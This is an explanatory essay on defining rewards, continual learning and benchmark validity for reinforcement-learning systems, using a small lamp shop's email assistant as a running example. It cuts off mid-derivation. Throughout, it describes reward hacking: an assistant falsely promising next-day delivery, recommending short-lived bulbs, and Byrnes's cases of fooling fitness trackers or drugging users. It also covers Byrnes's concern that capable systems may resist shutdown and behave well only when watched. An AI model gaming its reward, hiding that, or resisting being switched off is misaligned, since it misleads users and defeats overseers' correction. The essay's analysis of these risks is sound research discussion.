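# Defining reward and progress for AI systems that learn in the real world, and what benchmarks miss

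## Reward, progress and benchmarks: the background

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned higher rewards more likely. Developers usually finish this training before they release a system, but some systems keep learning afterwards from what users do, experiments or physical trials. Whoever runs such a system has to decide what the reward should be and how to tell whether the system is improving.

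A small online lamp shop might use an AI assistant to answer customer emails about late parcels, cracked shades, refunds and bulb fittings. Every night, the shop would retrain the assistant on the day's emails, the assistant's replies and what happened next. For the reward, the shop could use customers' thumbs up or down on each reply, whether they wrote again about the same problem, how much it paid out in refunds, or whether they ordered again within three months. All of these are easy to log, but they would produce quite different assistants.

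Suppose the share of thumbs up rises from 70% to 85% over six months. The owner cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the assistant has improved. It may have learned to hand out vouchers, or its customers may have become easier to please. If the six months ran from Christmas to June, the early ratings came from people whose presents had not arrived, and the later ones from people shopping for things like reading lamps.

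### The learning loop

The usual description of reinforcement learning (RL) comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They divide the world into an agent, which is the system that learns, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will.

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, $S_t$. For the shop, the state is the new email, the order record and any earlier messages from the same customer. The agent then picks an action $A_t$, which is a reply, perhaps with a refund attached. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and observes a new state. The reward is always a single number, such as 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for anything else. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in a given state. At night, the shop runs training, which adjusts the policy so that replies that received more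 reward in similar situations become more likely.

What the training tries to make large is the total reward over time, and where the interaction has no natural end, engineers usually count later rewards for less. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey of statistical problems in the field, give the standard form:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

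Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen under it, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The sum behaves roughly as if it stopped after $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Suppose the reward counts orders, a step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The assistant is then trained to maximize orders over roughly the next ten days, and an order placed a month later counts for about 4% of its value. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the same order counts for about 74%. Whoever at the shop sets $\gamma$ is therefore deciding, quite possibly without realizing it, how much next month's orders count.

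An engineer could also treat each email as a separate problem, a set-up called a contextual bandit. This is simpler and very common, but it cannot represent any effect of today's reply on later emails.

### Objective, reward and measure

The true objective is what the people responsible for a system want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. The shop's owner wants the assistant to solve people's problems and tell them the truth, at a cost the shop can afford. The reward is the number that the nightly training tries to increase, for instance one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The measure of progress is whatever the owner looks at after six months to decide whether to keep the assistant. People often confuse these three, partly because they are nearly the same in the best-known successes of RL.

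Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds that anything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single received number, the reward. Even if this is right, it only implies that a suitable reward exists, and somebody still has to find it. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, reviews some famous cases and finds that people designed the reward by hand each time. For the board game Go, it was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before that, which is about as close to the true objective as a reward can get. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers used a weighted sum of signals from the game, which Dota experts designed at the start of the project. In a separate experiment, an agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's researchers trained an agent to race in the driving game Gran Turismo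 by rewarding progress around the track. When the opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect reward without risking a crash, so the researchers added a reward for overtaking.

Sony's team could spot the trouble because a race has a clear winner. A shop's thumbs ratings are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective, and the owner has no clear result to check them against. Defining the true objective is laborious even for researchers with tidy problems. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) contrasts proxies with true objectives, such as the share of people who click with the share who buy. To settle the true objectives for a set of games, simulated robots and business tasks, the paper's team put five experts through three rounds of rating and required at least 80% agreement.

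*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that the choice of number matters because it determines how the possible policies are ranked. A different number generally gives a different ranking. For example, an assistant that refunds every complaint would rank above one that asks for a photo of the damage if the number is thumbs-up ratings, but below it if the number is refund costs. A better learning algorithm does not correct a wrong ranking, because it only finds the top-ranked policy sooner.

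Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. Suppose a shop's AI assistant is rewarded when customers click a thumbs-up, and it learns to tell everyone that their parcel will arrive tomorrow. Customers click at once, so the reward is recorded before the parcel fails to arrive. Sutton and Barto describe the same problem in chess, without using the term. If the designer rewards an agent for taking pieces, it may find a way to take them while losing the game. They advise using the reward to specify the result and leaving the method open. That works for chess, but nobody knows how to specify the result the shop wants.

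If the owner judges progress by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that she trains the system on, a rise in those ratings mostly confirms that the training works. To learn anything about progress toward her true objective, she needs some evidence that the training never used.

### Freezing a system, or letting it learn

Most AI systems do not learn while in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, describes the usual process for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network. Developers adjust the weights in large rounds of training, then freeze them and release the model. Praising an answer does not change the weights, and what looks like memory of earlier chats is typically a separate store of notes that the model can look up.

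Freezing has advantages. People use the same system that the developer tested, and pranksters cannot retrain it by praising the wrong things. It suits some problems very well. Sony's racing agent, for example, learned in simulation and then competed with a fixed policy. Gazi and colleagues say this was possible because the simulator was realistic enough for long practice and the task hardly changed between races. The lamp shop meets neither condition, because nobody has a faithful simulator of annoyed customers, and couriers, prices, stock and customers' moods change all year. This drift is called non-stationarity, which means that the world, the users or the goal change over time, so past success predicts future success less well.

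In continual learning, a system keeps learning from its own experience after release. The shop's nightly retraining is a modest form of this, because the assistant changes only overnight and stays fixed during the day. Gazi and colleagues describe a fuller version, a cycle in which a system learns during use, people analyse the data between deployments, and a revised system is then deployed. Recommendation feeds on social media already do something similar.

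Learning after release has its own problems. When a neural network trains on new material, it tends to overwrite what it knew, often suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on two weeks of emails about late Christmas parcels could erase the assistant's knowledge of bulb fittings, unless the shop mixes old emails in with the new. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned, according to Transformer, that safety tests on a model may no longer be valid once it keeps learning after release.

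### Rewards that a program can check

For some work the problem of the reward looks close to solved. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes, such as a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right one) or a known answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, gives the basic idea: for many tasks it is hard to demonstrate a good method but easy to check a result. So the developer lets the model attempt the problem in its own way, checks where it ended up and reinforces the routes that led to correct answers. Mathematics and code suit this because someone has fixed the answer or the tests beforehand, and a machine can apply them thousands of times at little cost, with the same verdict every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, factual questions with an entry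 in a database, and games. In its notation, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the correct one, and verify is the outcome of the check. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

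The *Guide* says the main advantage of using a check is that there is no learned model of human taste to fool. The one failure it allows for is an answer that passes the check without being correct. That exception is quite large, because many everyday checks test only necessary conditions, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. A failure is evidence that the answer is wrong, but an answer can pass and still have faults that the check doesn't cover. Checks can also reject correct answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a program which matches final answers may reject a correct solution because of its formatting. The same text says the reward need not be perfect as long as increasing it improves performance on the real task, which seems the right standard.

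The shop can write a program to run checks of this sort, such as whether the order number exists, whether the refund is no more than the price and whether the reply is in the customer's language. A reply can pass all of these checks and still be useless or rude.

For work without agreed criteria, developers mostly fall back on a reward model, a second network that they train on people's preferences between answers. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes reward models as covering far more tasks than automatic checks but being less reliable. The paper proposes recasting open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. In the shop's case, a person would still have to decide beforehand which of two replies was better. Another option is a grounded reward, which comes from measured consequences, such as whether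 the customer sends the lamp back.

### Benchmarks as yardstick and target

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern form to AI researchers' repeated failure to deliver on ambitious promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. As such promises kept failing, the American defence research agency DARPA, which paid for much of the work, needed a way to measure progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone trained on the same public data and a referee scored the entries on data the competitors had not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers who had been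 getting results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour.

The score is usually an average. The owner might set aside 500 old emails, each with a note of how she would want it handled, and count how many the assistant handles that way. If it gets 430 right, it scores 86%. She can treat that score as a forecast for new emails only if three conditions set out by Freiesleben and Zezulka hold. First, the test emails must have played no part in building the assistant, so they have to stay out of the nightly training. Second, they must be independent draws from the same population as the future emails, so a batch from June isn't suitable for predicting performance in December. Third, there must be enough of them. With 500 emails, chance alone typically moves a score of 86% by about a point and a half either way, so a rise to 87% is little evidence that the assistant has improved.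 Test makers often don't account for chance when they compare scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Beating the best published score became the normal way to justify a new method, so benchmarks became targets as well as measures. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a benchmark turns performance into something developers can optimise directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, the owner might tell her software supplier that she will renew the contract if the assistant scores 95% on her 500 emails. If the supplier then adds those emails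 to the nightly training, the assistant might score 97%, but that score would be a worse guide to how it handles new emails than the earlier 86% was.

This can happen with published benchmarks even when no one cheats. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three causes: training on public data that happens to include the test items, selective reporting, and tuning towards the raters' tastes. It can also happen when the test hasn't leaked. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites results from IFBench, a test on which models trained to obey a small set of checkable instructions did poorly on new ones.

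In practice, the problem is less severe than the law would suggest, at least for a while. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, recounts how researchers competed for nearly a decade on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, which by the textbook should have ruined it as a test. Models' scores did not carry over to other collections of images, but the better model on ImageNet was generally the better model elsewhere, even on a deliberately messy collection that researchers built to be unlike it. Hardt is less confident about language models, because they train on so much of the internet that outsiders can't tell which ones score well simply because their training prepared them for the test. The owner may therefore be able to use a test to choose between two suppliers, even if she can learn little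 from it about how well either will serve her customers.

That last gap is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The score measures performance on the task, and any conclusion about the phenomenon depends on further assumptions that somebody has to state and defend. At the shop, the phenomenon is good customer service. The 500 emails can show that the assistant offers refunds where the owner would, but not whether the refunds reached the customers or what happened to the people who gave up and never wrote.

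The owner has two questions, which people who run far larger systems share. Why is it so hard to write a good reward for open-ended work, when she can usually recognise a good reply when she sees one? And why could a test suite still miss what matters to her, even if it held tens of thousands of emails instead of 500?

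## The case for taking rewards from the world, and the objections

One answer to the owner's first question is that she should stop grading replies and reward the assistant for what happens after it sends them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue for this on a much larger scale. Silver worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, and Sutton co-wrote the standard RL textbook. They expect the next generation of AI systems to learn mostly from their own long-running experience of the world, and they think human judgement, as developers now use it, holds such systems back.

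### Judging before the consequences

When developers train a language model on human preferences, an expert decides whether the model's proposal is good, or picks the best of several, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. For example, a health assistant trained this way learns to give the advice that its raters approve of. If an odd-looking exercise plan would work better than anything the raters recommend, and they mark it down, training steers the assistant away from it.

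The ceiling is probably higher than this argument suggests, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. But the argument holds for strategies that experts underrate. AlphaZero, for example, a later program that taught itself chess and Go, found strategies that changed how people play both games. AlphaProof, a system for mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In all of these cases, the reward came from an exact check. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this kind never extended to open-ended problems, where there are many possible rewards and most look ill-defined.

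For those problems they propose grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences. An assistant that teaches languages could learn from exam results, a system searching for stronger materials from measurements of tensile strength, and one working on global warming from carbon dioxide levels. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone's report on whether a cake they ate was tasty is grounded, but an expert's mark for the recipe is not. A click on the lamp shop's thumbs-up button is grounded if the customer makes it after the parcel has arrived, but not if they make it on reading the reply, because they are then judging the reply before seeing its consequences.

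### Letting the user adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton list some two dozen signals that a system could use, among them profit, likes, error rates, hunger and energy consumption. They accept that a system built to maximise any one of them would not reliably do what its user asked. Their remedy, which they offer as a sketch, is to make the reward itself adjustable. A neural network takes in the system's dealings with the user and with the world, and outputs a single number. In the simplest version that number would be a weighted sum,

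$$r_w = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_n g_n$$

where each $g$ is a measured signal and each weight $w$ sets how much that signal counts. Learning then runs on two levels. At the lower level, the system looks for the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most $r_w$ over time. At the upper level, feedback from the user changes the weights, with the aim of finding a $w$ whose policy satisfies the user.

One of their examples is a user who asks an assistant to "improve my fitness". The network might build the reward from the user's heart rate, sleep duration and step count, all recorded by a wearable device. Suppose the assistant tries various suggestions and finds that evening runs add 4,000 steps a day but cut the user's sleep by forty minutes. With the starting weights that is a net gain, so it suggests more evening runs. After a month the user reports feeling worn out. In response, the upper level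 moves weight from steps to sleep, and the assistant starts learning from the new reward. In that time the user has made perhaps a dozen comments, while the device has taken readings all day. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human data of this kind can direct a great deal of learning that needs no human.

This scheme still relies on human judgement, but to choose the measures rather than to grade each suggestion. Someone has to decide that heart rate, sleep and steps will stand for fitness, which makes them proxies. The user's reported satisfaction is a further proxy for whatever the user would want on reflection.

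### Why a system might never stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many companies already receive grounded signals from systems in use and waste them. Under the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", engineers retrain a frozen policy only once its performance has fallen far enough for someone to act. Their alternative applies to what they call measurable deployment, where the system has too little capacity, data or time to find the best possible policy, but a reward signal is still available after release. They borrow a definition under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning, and argue that measurable deployment always meets this definition.

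The argument rests on Khurram Javed and Sutton's Big World Hypothesis (2024), which holds that the real world is more complex than any agent in it can represent. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton reasons that the world contains many other agents, so no single agent could model all of it accurately. Every policy is therefore an approximation, and an agent does best by fitting it to the part of the world it is in and refitting it as it moves. Researchers have often represented this limit by capping the agent's size. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) object that such caps can be ad hoc, and describe a setting in which an agent of any size is limited because it is part of its environment. The hypothesis has exceptions in practice. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, for example, so the program that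 plays it has nothing left to learn.

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of non-stationarity that make a frozen policy go stale:

- The system's own actions. If the shop's assistant hands out vouchers freely, customers learn to ask for them.
- Outside change. Couriers go bankrupt, and people buy different lamps in November than in May.
- Evolving goals. The owner may want growth one year and cash the next, or a new consumer law may change what she is allowed to offer.
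- Novelty. Some situations will be unlike anything in the training data, including rare disasters such as a batch of lamps that catches fire.

They drop the standard assumption that an agent can meet the same state twice in order to represent all this. The environment is a function $e(h, a)$, which gives the probabilities of the next observation after the entire history $h$ and an action $a$. The history always grows, so no situation recurs exactly, and later responses depend on every earlier action. As a demonstration, they let rust build up in the joint of a simulated pendulum. A frozen policy failed as friction increased, while a policy that kept learning still worked. They also point to commercial gains at Cursor, which makes a code editor, and at the ride-hailing company Lyft.

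When Behdin and colleagues discuss objections, they restrict their claim to cases where an evaluative signal "exists and can be trusted". That is a large restriction. The pendulum meets it easily because whoever builds a simulation can write the reward into it, but the lamp shop's original problem was finding a signal to trust. They also say that many deployed systems have reliable feedback, such as click-through rates, revenue and how often users accept a suggestion. A click-through rate reliably measures clicks, but clicks are only a proxy for the real goal.

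Two of the four sources on Behdin and colleagues' own list also affect the reward signal, which makes the condition harder to meet. Customers who have come to expect vouchers will rate a good reply without one lower than they would have a year earlier. When the owner's goal changes, a reward designed for the old goal still measures that goal. In either case, a system that keeps learning from the signal will move away from what the owner wants, whereas a frozen one would at least have stayed where it was. They do consider degrading sensors and feedback that arrives late or not at all, but a signal can arrive on time from working equipment and still be the wrong one. They establish only that someone who has a good reward should keep using it after release.

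### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give RL agents acceptable motives, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will probably learn by RL. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for the reward would fail, mainly because grounded signals invite specification gaming, his term for reward hacking.

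He uses their fitness example. If the reward depends on the steps a wearable tracker registers, a capable system can take the tracker off the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If it depends on the sleep the device records, the system can drug the user. A system rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result in five years' time has reason to gather money for tutors, by theft if necessary, or to bribe the examiner. The signals in these cases are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, since the shaken tracker gives real readings from a real sensor. The shop could have a milder version of the problem. If the owner rewards the assistant when a customer orders again within three months, the assistant could learn to recommend bulbs that burn out after ten weeks, and the repeat orders would all be genuine.

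Silver has suggested, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, that feedback from people would catch such behaviour. A system told to make paperclips would notice people's distress once it made too many, and would change the mixture of signals it was pursuing. Byrnes replies that the system has to measure distress and satisfaction as well, and can force or manufacture the readings. He also argues that the two-level scheme doesn't escape the problem because, in the notation above, no setting of the weights $w$ would make a sufficiently capable system's policy $\pi_w$ safe. If so, a better way of choosing $w$ would not help. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, which Byrnes published later in 2025, gives another example. A designer may want to penalise lying, but the penalty can only apply when something detects the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught.

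Byrnes accepts that rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, might remove the motive for elaborate schemes. But it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton regard as a main attraction of their approach.

How much of this applies today depends on what the system can do. An app that can only send messages cannot drug anyone, and rewarding it for steps will mostly get people to walk more. Byrnes accepts this. He describes the usual response to hacks as a debugging loop: engineers train the system, watch it, switch it off when it misbehaves, and change the reward or the training environment. He expects this to work well for some time. He also exempts today's language models from his most pessimistic claims, because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. He predicts that the loop will fail once a system plans well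 enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle and to behave well while anyone is watching. He thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, but that nobody has a credible plan for one.

Byrnes makes the moderate claim that a system which optimizes any measured signal hard enough will find ways to raise it that its designers did not want. He also makes the more drastic claim that a powerful enough system will do this dangerously and conceal it. A reader can accept the moderate claim and doubt the drastic one, but the moderate claim is enough to create a problem for the shop.

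### Whether users would notice

The best reply comes from people who train a product this way and have a commercial interest in the answer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor updates a coding model from its users' responses. They agree that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects responses and converts them into a reward. But they add that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and no other signal exposes the cheating. Real users are trying to finish their work, and they object when the model gets in the way. Each attempted hack therefore amounts to a bug report that the company can use to repair the reward. This is Silver's point about distress signals, applied to an existing product.

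The reply holds only if the reward captures what users want. The company's experience also suggests that users are somewhat less reliable at exposing faults than the reply implies. The model once learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, and Jackson and colleagues say they caught this through monitoring. Users are good at exposing a fault if they see it soon, connect it with the system and take the trouble to react. Code that crashes in front of a programmer meets these conditions, but a bulb that dies in August probably does not, because few customers will trace it to a recommendation they received in June.

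A company that already runs such a loop could test the moderate claim. It would need a measure that it never trains on, such as an audit that follows a random sample of cases to their end. It would also need a log of every reward hack, recording when the hack began, when someone found it and whether that person was a user or an engineer. Repeating the test with increasingly strong models would show whether detection keeps up. Jackson and colleagues are right about systems of that strength if users go on finding most hacks within days and the audit results improve along with the reward. Byrnes is right if the reward rises while the audit results stay flat and complaints dwindle.

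Good results would not refute the drastic claim, because Byrnes expects the loop to appear to work well until late and thinks debugging would remove the warning signs along with the faults. To test the claim, researchers would have to place a capable model in a sealed environment, give it a reward with a flaw that its users cannot see, and observe whether it exploits the flaw and whether it hides this.

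### Rewards that a system can practise on

Even an accurate reward signal may teach a system very little. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, notes that AI systems have been slower to learn to operate a computer than to write code, even though tasks such as ordering an item online or filing a tax return are easy to verify. He suspects that much of the reason is that a domain also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run a great many attempts in parallel against a simulator that starts from the same point and behaves the same way every time. Developers can have a thousand copies of a model try to add the same feature to the same software project, but if they sent a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect the bots and block them. They can build replicas of popular websites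 for practice, but this takes a lot of labour, at least until AI systems can build the replicas themselves.

Some skills have to be tried in the real world because no replica is good enough. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably for a day and helping a candidate win an election. All of them have clear outcomes, and profit is on Silver and Sutton's list of signals. But the results may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether that speech mattered.

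Suppose a certain way of opening a case raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Detecting that difference reliably by comparing results would take about 10,000 cases with the opening and 10,000 without. A data centre can run that many attempts at a coding problem, but no law firm will ever try that many comparable cases, and the law would change in the meantime. People manage with far fewer examples, and Patel's underlying complaint is that AI systems, during training, do not. Measurable deployment also faces this difficulty, since a young company can have trustworthy profit figures but receive only a handful of them before it has to decide what to do next.

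Sutton and Javed also object to relying on simulators. Sutton says that any simulation is tiny compared with the world, and that nobody can generate synthetic data on what is going on in another person's mind. Javed accepts that self-driving companies have trained successfully in simulation, but points out that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it didn't match real roads. Both would rather the agent learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. Patel discusses a similar idea, which he calls dreaming, but treats it as speculative. He cites EfficientZero as a precedent. It learned Atari games from two hours of play by running dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one, though an Atari game is much easier to model than real-world events such as elections.

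The large AI companies are betting that they can avoid most of this. According to Patel, they train models on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of simulated environments, and expect the models to learn general problem-solving habits, such as recovering from errors and making progress on a vague assignment. A model with those habits could learn a new job from what it reads and does while working, with no change to its weights. New employees often need six months to become useful, and a model that could keep six months of work in its context might become useful too. Training would still be wasteful, but the companies pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

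Patel calls this an open empirical question and acknowledges that models have been completing steadily longer and more ambitious tasks. His evidence on the other side is thin, mainly a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short stretches of text may get worse on long ones. Patel reads this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks do not carry over fully to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Better evidence would come from giving models with increasing amounts of this training work that resembles none of it, where only the real world can supply the results. If their results in small businesses or court cases improved in step with their results on the simulated tasks, the bet would look sound.

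### Learning without an outside reward

Patel himself expects models to go on learning from their work after release, and one method he discusses for this, on-policy self-distillation, needs no outside reward. Suppose the shop's assistant has spent a week handling customers' emails, with the whole week's correspondence in its context. By Friday it handles them better than it did on Monday, because the earlier emails show which courier is running late and which lamp keeps arriving cracked. When the session ends, it loses everything it learned that hasn't been trained into its weights.

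The method uses one model in two roles. The teacher is the model with the week's correspondence in view, and the student is the same model without it. The student attempts a task $x$ and writes an answer $y$ word by word. At each word, the training compares the probabilities that the student gave to the possible next words with those the teacher would have given, and adjusts the student to reduce

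$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the week's correspondence, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts, mistakes included. Patel sees two advantages over RL with verifiable rewards. The method needs no outside check, and the student gets a correction at every word instead of one number for the whole attempt. He also prefers it to training the model to reproduce the week's transcript, because memorising every email doesn't make anyone better at a job. However, once the student makes a serious error, the rest of its answer follows from that error, and the teacher's corrections to the rest are of little use. One proposed fix is for the teacher to rewrite the answer from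 that point on.

The formula contains no term for whether the teacher is right. Suppose that during the week the assistant has correctly worked out that one courier is unreliable, but has also come to believe that angry customers calm down when it promises delivery by Monday. The student learns both equally efficiently, so a separate method is needed to choose which lessons to keep.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a commercial version in which the company makes part of that decision in advance. When the model makes a mistake during a long task, such as calling a software tool that does not exist, the training process inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint acts as teacher for the model without it. Each hint describes an improvement the company wants. Cursor also keeps an ordinary reward for the task as a whole, so self-distillation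 supplements a reward here.

In Patel's picture of late 2027, the user works alongside the system for a week and then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the system learned. This reward comes from a person and is sparse, at 52 clicks a year. It improves on grading each reply immediately, because some of the consequences are known by the end of the week, though that is still far too early to reflect the outcome of a lawsuit. The single click also covers everything the system learned that week. If the owner clicks thumbs up on Friday because the inbox is empty and the customers seem calm, the assistant keeps both what it learned about the courier and its habit of promising delivery by Monday.

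## What formal results say about writing a reward

Every reward has the problem that a single number stands in for everything the owner wants, and the Friday thumbs up is an extreme case. Researchers have proved theorems about which goals such a number can express and what a system does to the things the number leaves out. The theorems describe idealised systems, so whether they apply to a real system depends on their assumptions.

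### Which goals a single number can express

The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal can be expressed as a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be true.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of what happened, such as every email and reply in a month. Because chance plays a part, the ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of a quiet month and a 10% chance of a month of angry calls. The paper proves that a suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking meets five conditions, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

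Completeness means that the owner has a view on any two gambles, either preferring one or judging them equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that people may be unable to rank. A shop owner may have no settled view on whether a blunt truth is better than a kind evasion, but a reward will rank them anyway. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can only encode goals whose values can all be compared on a common scale.

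Transitivity rules out circular preferences. One person seldom holds such preferences for long, but groups do. Suppose three partners own the shop and vote on priorities. One majority may prefer cheap service to fast, another fast to friendly, and a third friendly to cheap. No numerical score can match all three preferences, because cheap service would have to score both higher and lower than friendly service.

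Independence means that if the owner prefers plan A to plan B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and any third plan C to a coin flip between B and C. An ordinary budget can violate this condition. Suppose she wants the assistant to solve as many problems as possible while refunds average at most £100 a day. Plan A solves 60 problems a day and refunds £100. Plan B solves 80 but refunds £140, which is over budget, so she prefers A. Plan C solves 50 and refunds £40. A coin flip between A and C averages 55 problems and £70, while one between B and C averages 65 problems and £90. Both gambles are within budget, so she prefers the one with B. She could replace the budget with a fixed penalty for every pound refunded, but that would be a different goal, because she would then accept any overspend that solved enough problems.

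Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no gain could justify even a tiny risk of it. Suppose the owner prefers a good month to an ordinary month, and an ordinary month to a fatal lamp fire. There must then be some small risk of fire at which she would be indifferent between an ordinary month and a gamble that brings either a good month or a fire. An owner who would accept no extra risk of fire for any profit breaks this condition. She probably doesn't hold that preference, because she already accepts some risk of fire by selling electrical goods.

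A reward already exists for any ranking that meets these four conditions. Each history has a value, called its utility, and the reward for a step is the change in utility that it brings. But working out that change may require the entire history. Engineers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a further condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but it must not reverse or enlarge the difference. With this condition, utility takes the form

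$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t$ is a step, $h$ is everything that follows it, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1.

A wish for steady income can break this. Suppose a shop earns either 0 or 1 in the first month, with equal chances, and the owner then chooses 0 or 1 for the second. She scores each plan by its average total minus a penalty for variance. If she always takes the 1, the total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If she takes whichever number she did not get in the first month, the total is always 1. When the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second plan scores higher, even though she sometimes turns down money. A reward that depends only on the current month cannot produce that plan, because the right choice depends on the month before. Bowling and colleagues point out that the problem goes away if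 the state includes the earlier result.

They also cover the case where the person with the goal sees more than the system does. For instance, the owner may know which lamps came back cracked while the assistant sees only emails, and the reward can use what she knows. They don't think it matters that people often behave inconsistently, since someone can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. Their algorithm constructs the reward from the owner's ranking of gambles over entire futures of her shop. But if she could rank those gambles, she would already have done most of the work of writing the reward.

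### Goals that depend on more than one step

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started with the set of policies a designer would accept and asked whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies the best. They proved that for some sets, no such reward exists. There are also rankings of policies, and rankings of sequences of steps, that no Markov reward can express.

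A small example shows why. Suppose the assistant posts on the shop's social media page every morning and every evening, about either desk lamps ($a$) or floor lamps ($b$). Evening follows morning whatever it posts. The owner wants one post of each kind per day and does not mind the order, so "a then b" and "b then a" should both be optimal. She can choose four numbers: the rewards $r_1(a)$ and $r_1(b)$ for the morning, and $r_2(a)$ and $r_2(b)$ for the evening, with any discount already included. A day's value $V$ is the morning's reward plus the evening's, so

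$$V(a,b) + V(b,a) = r_1(a) + r_2(b) + r_1(b) + r_2(a) = V(a,a) + V(b,b)$$

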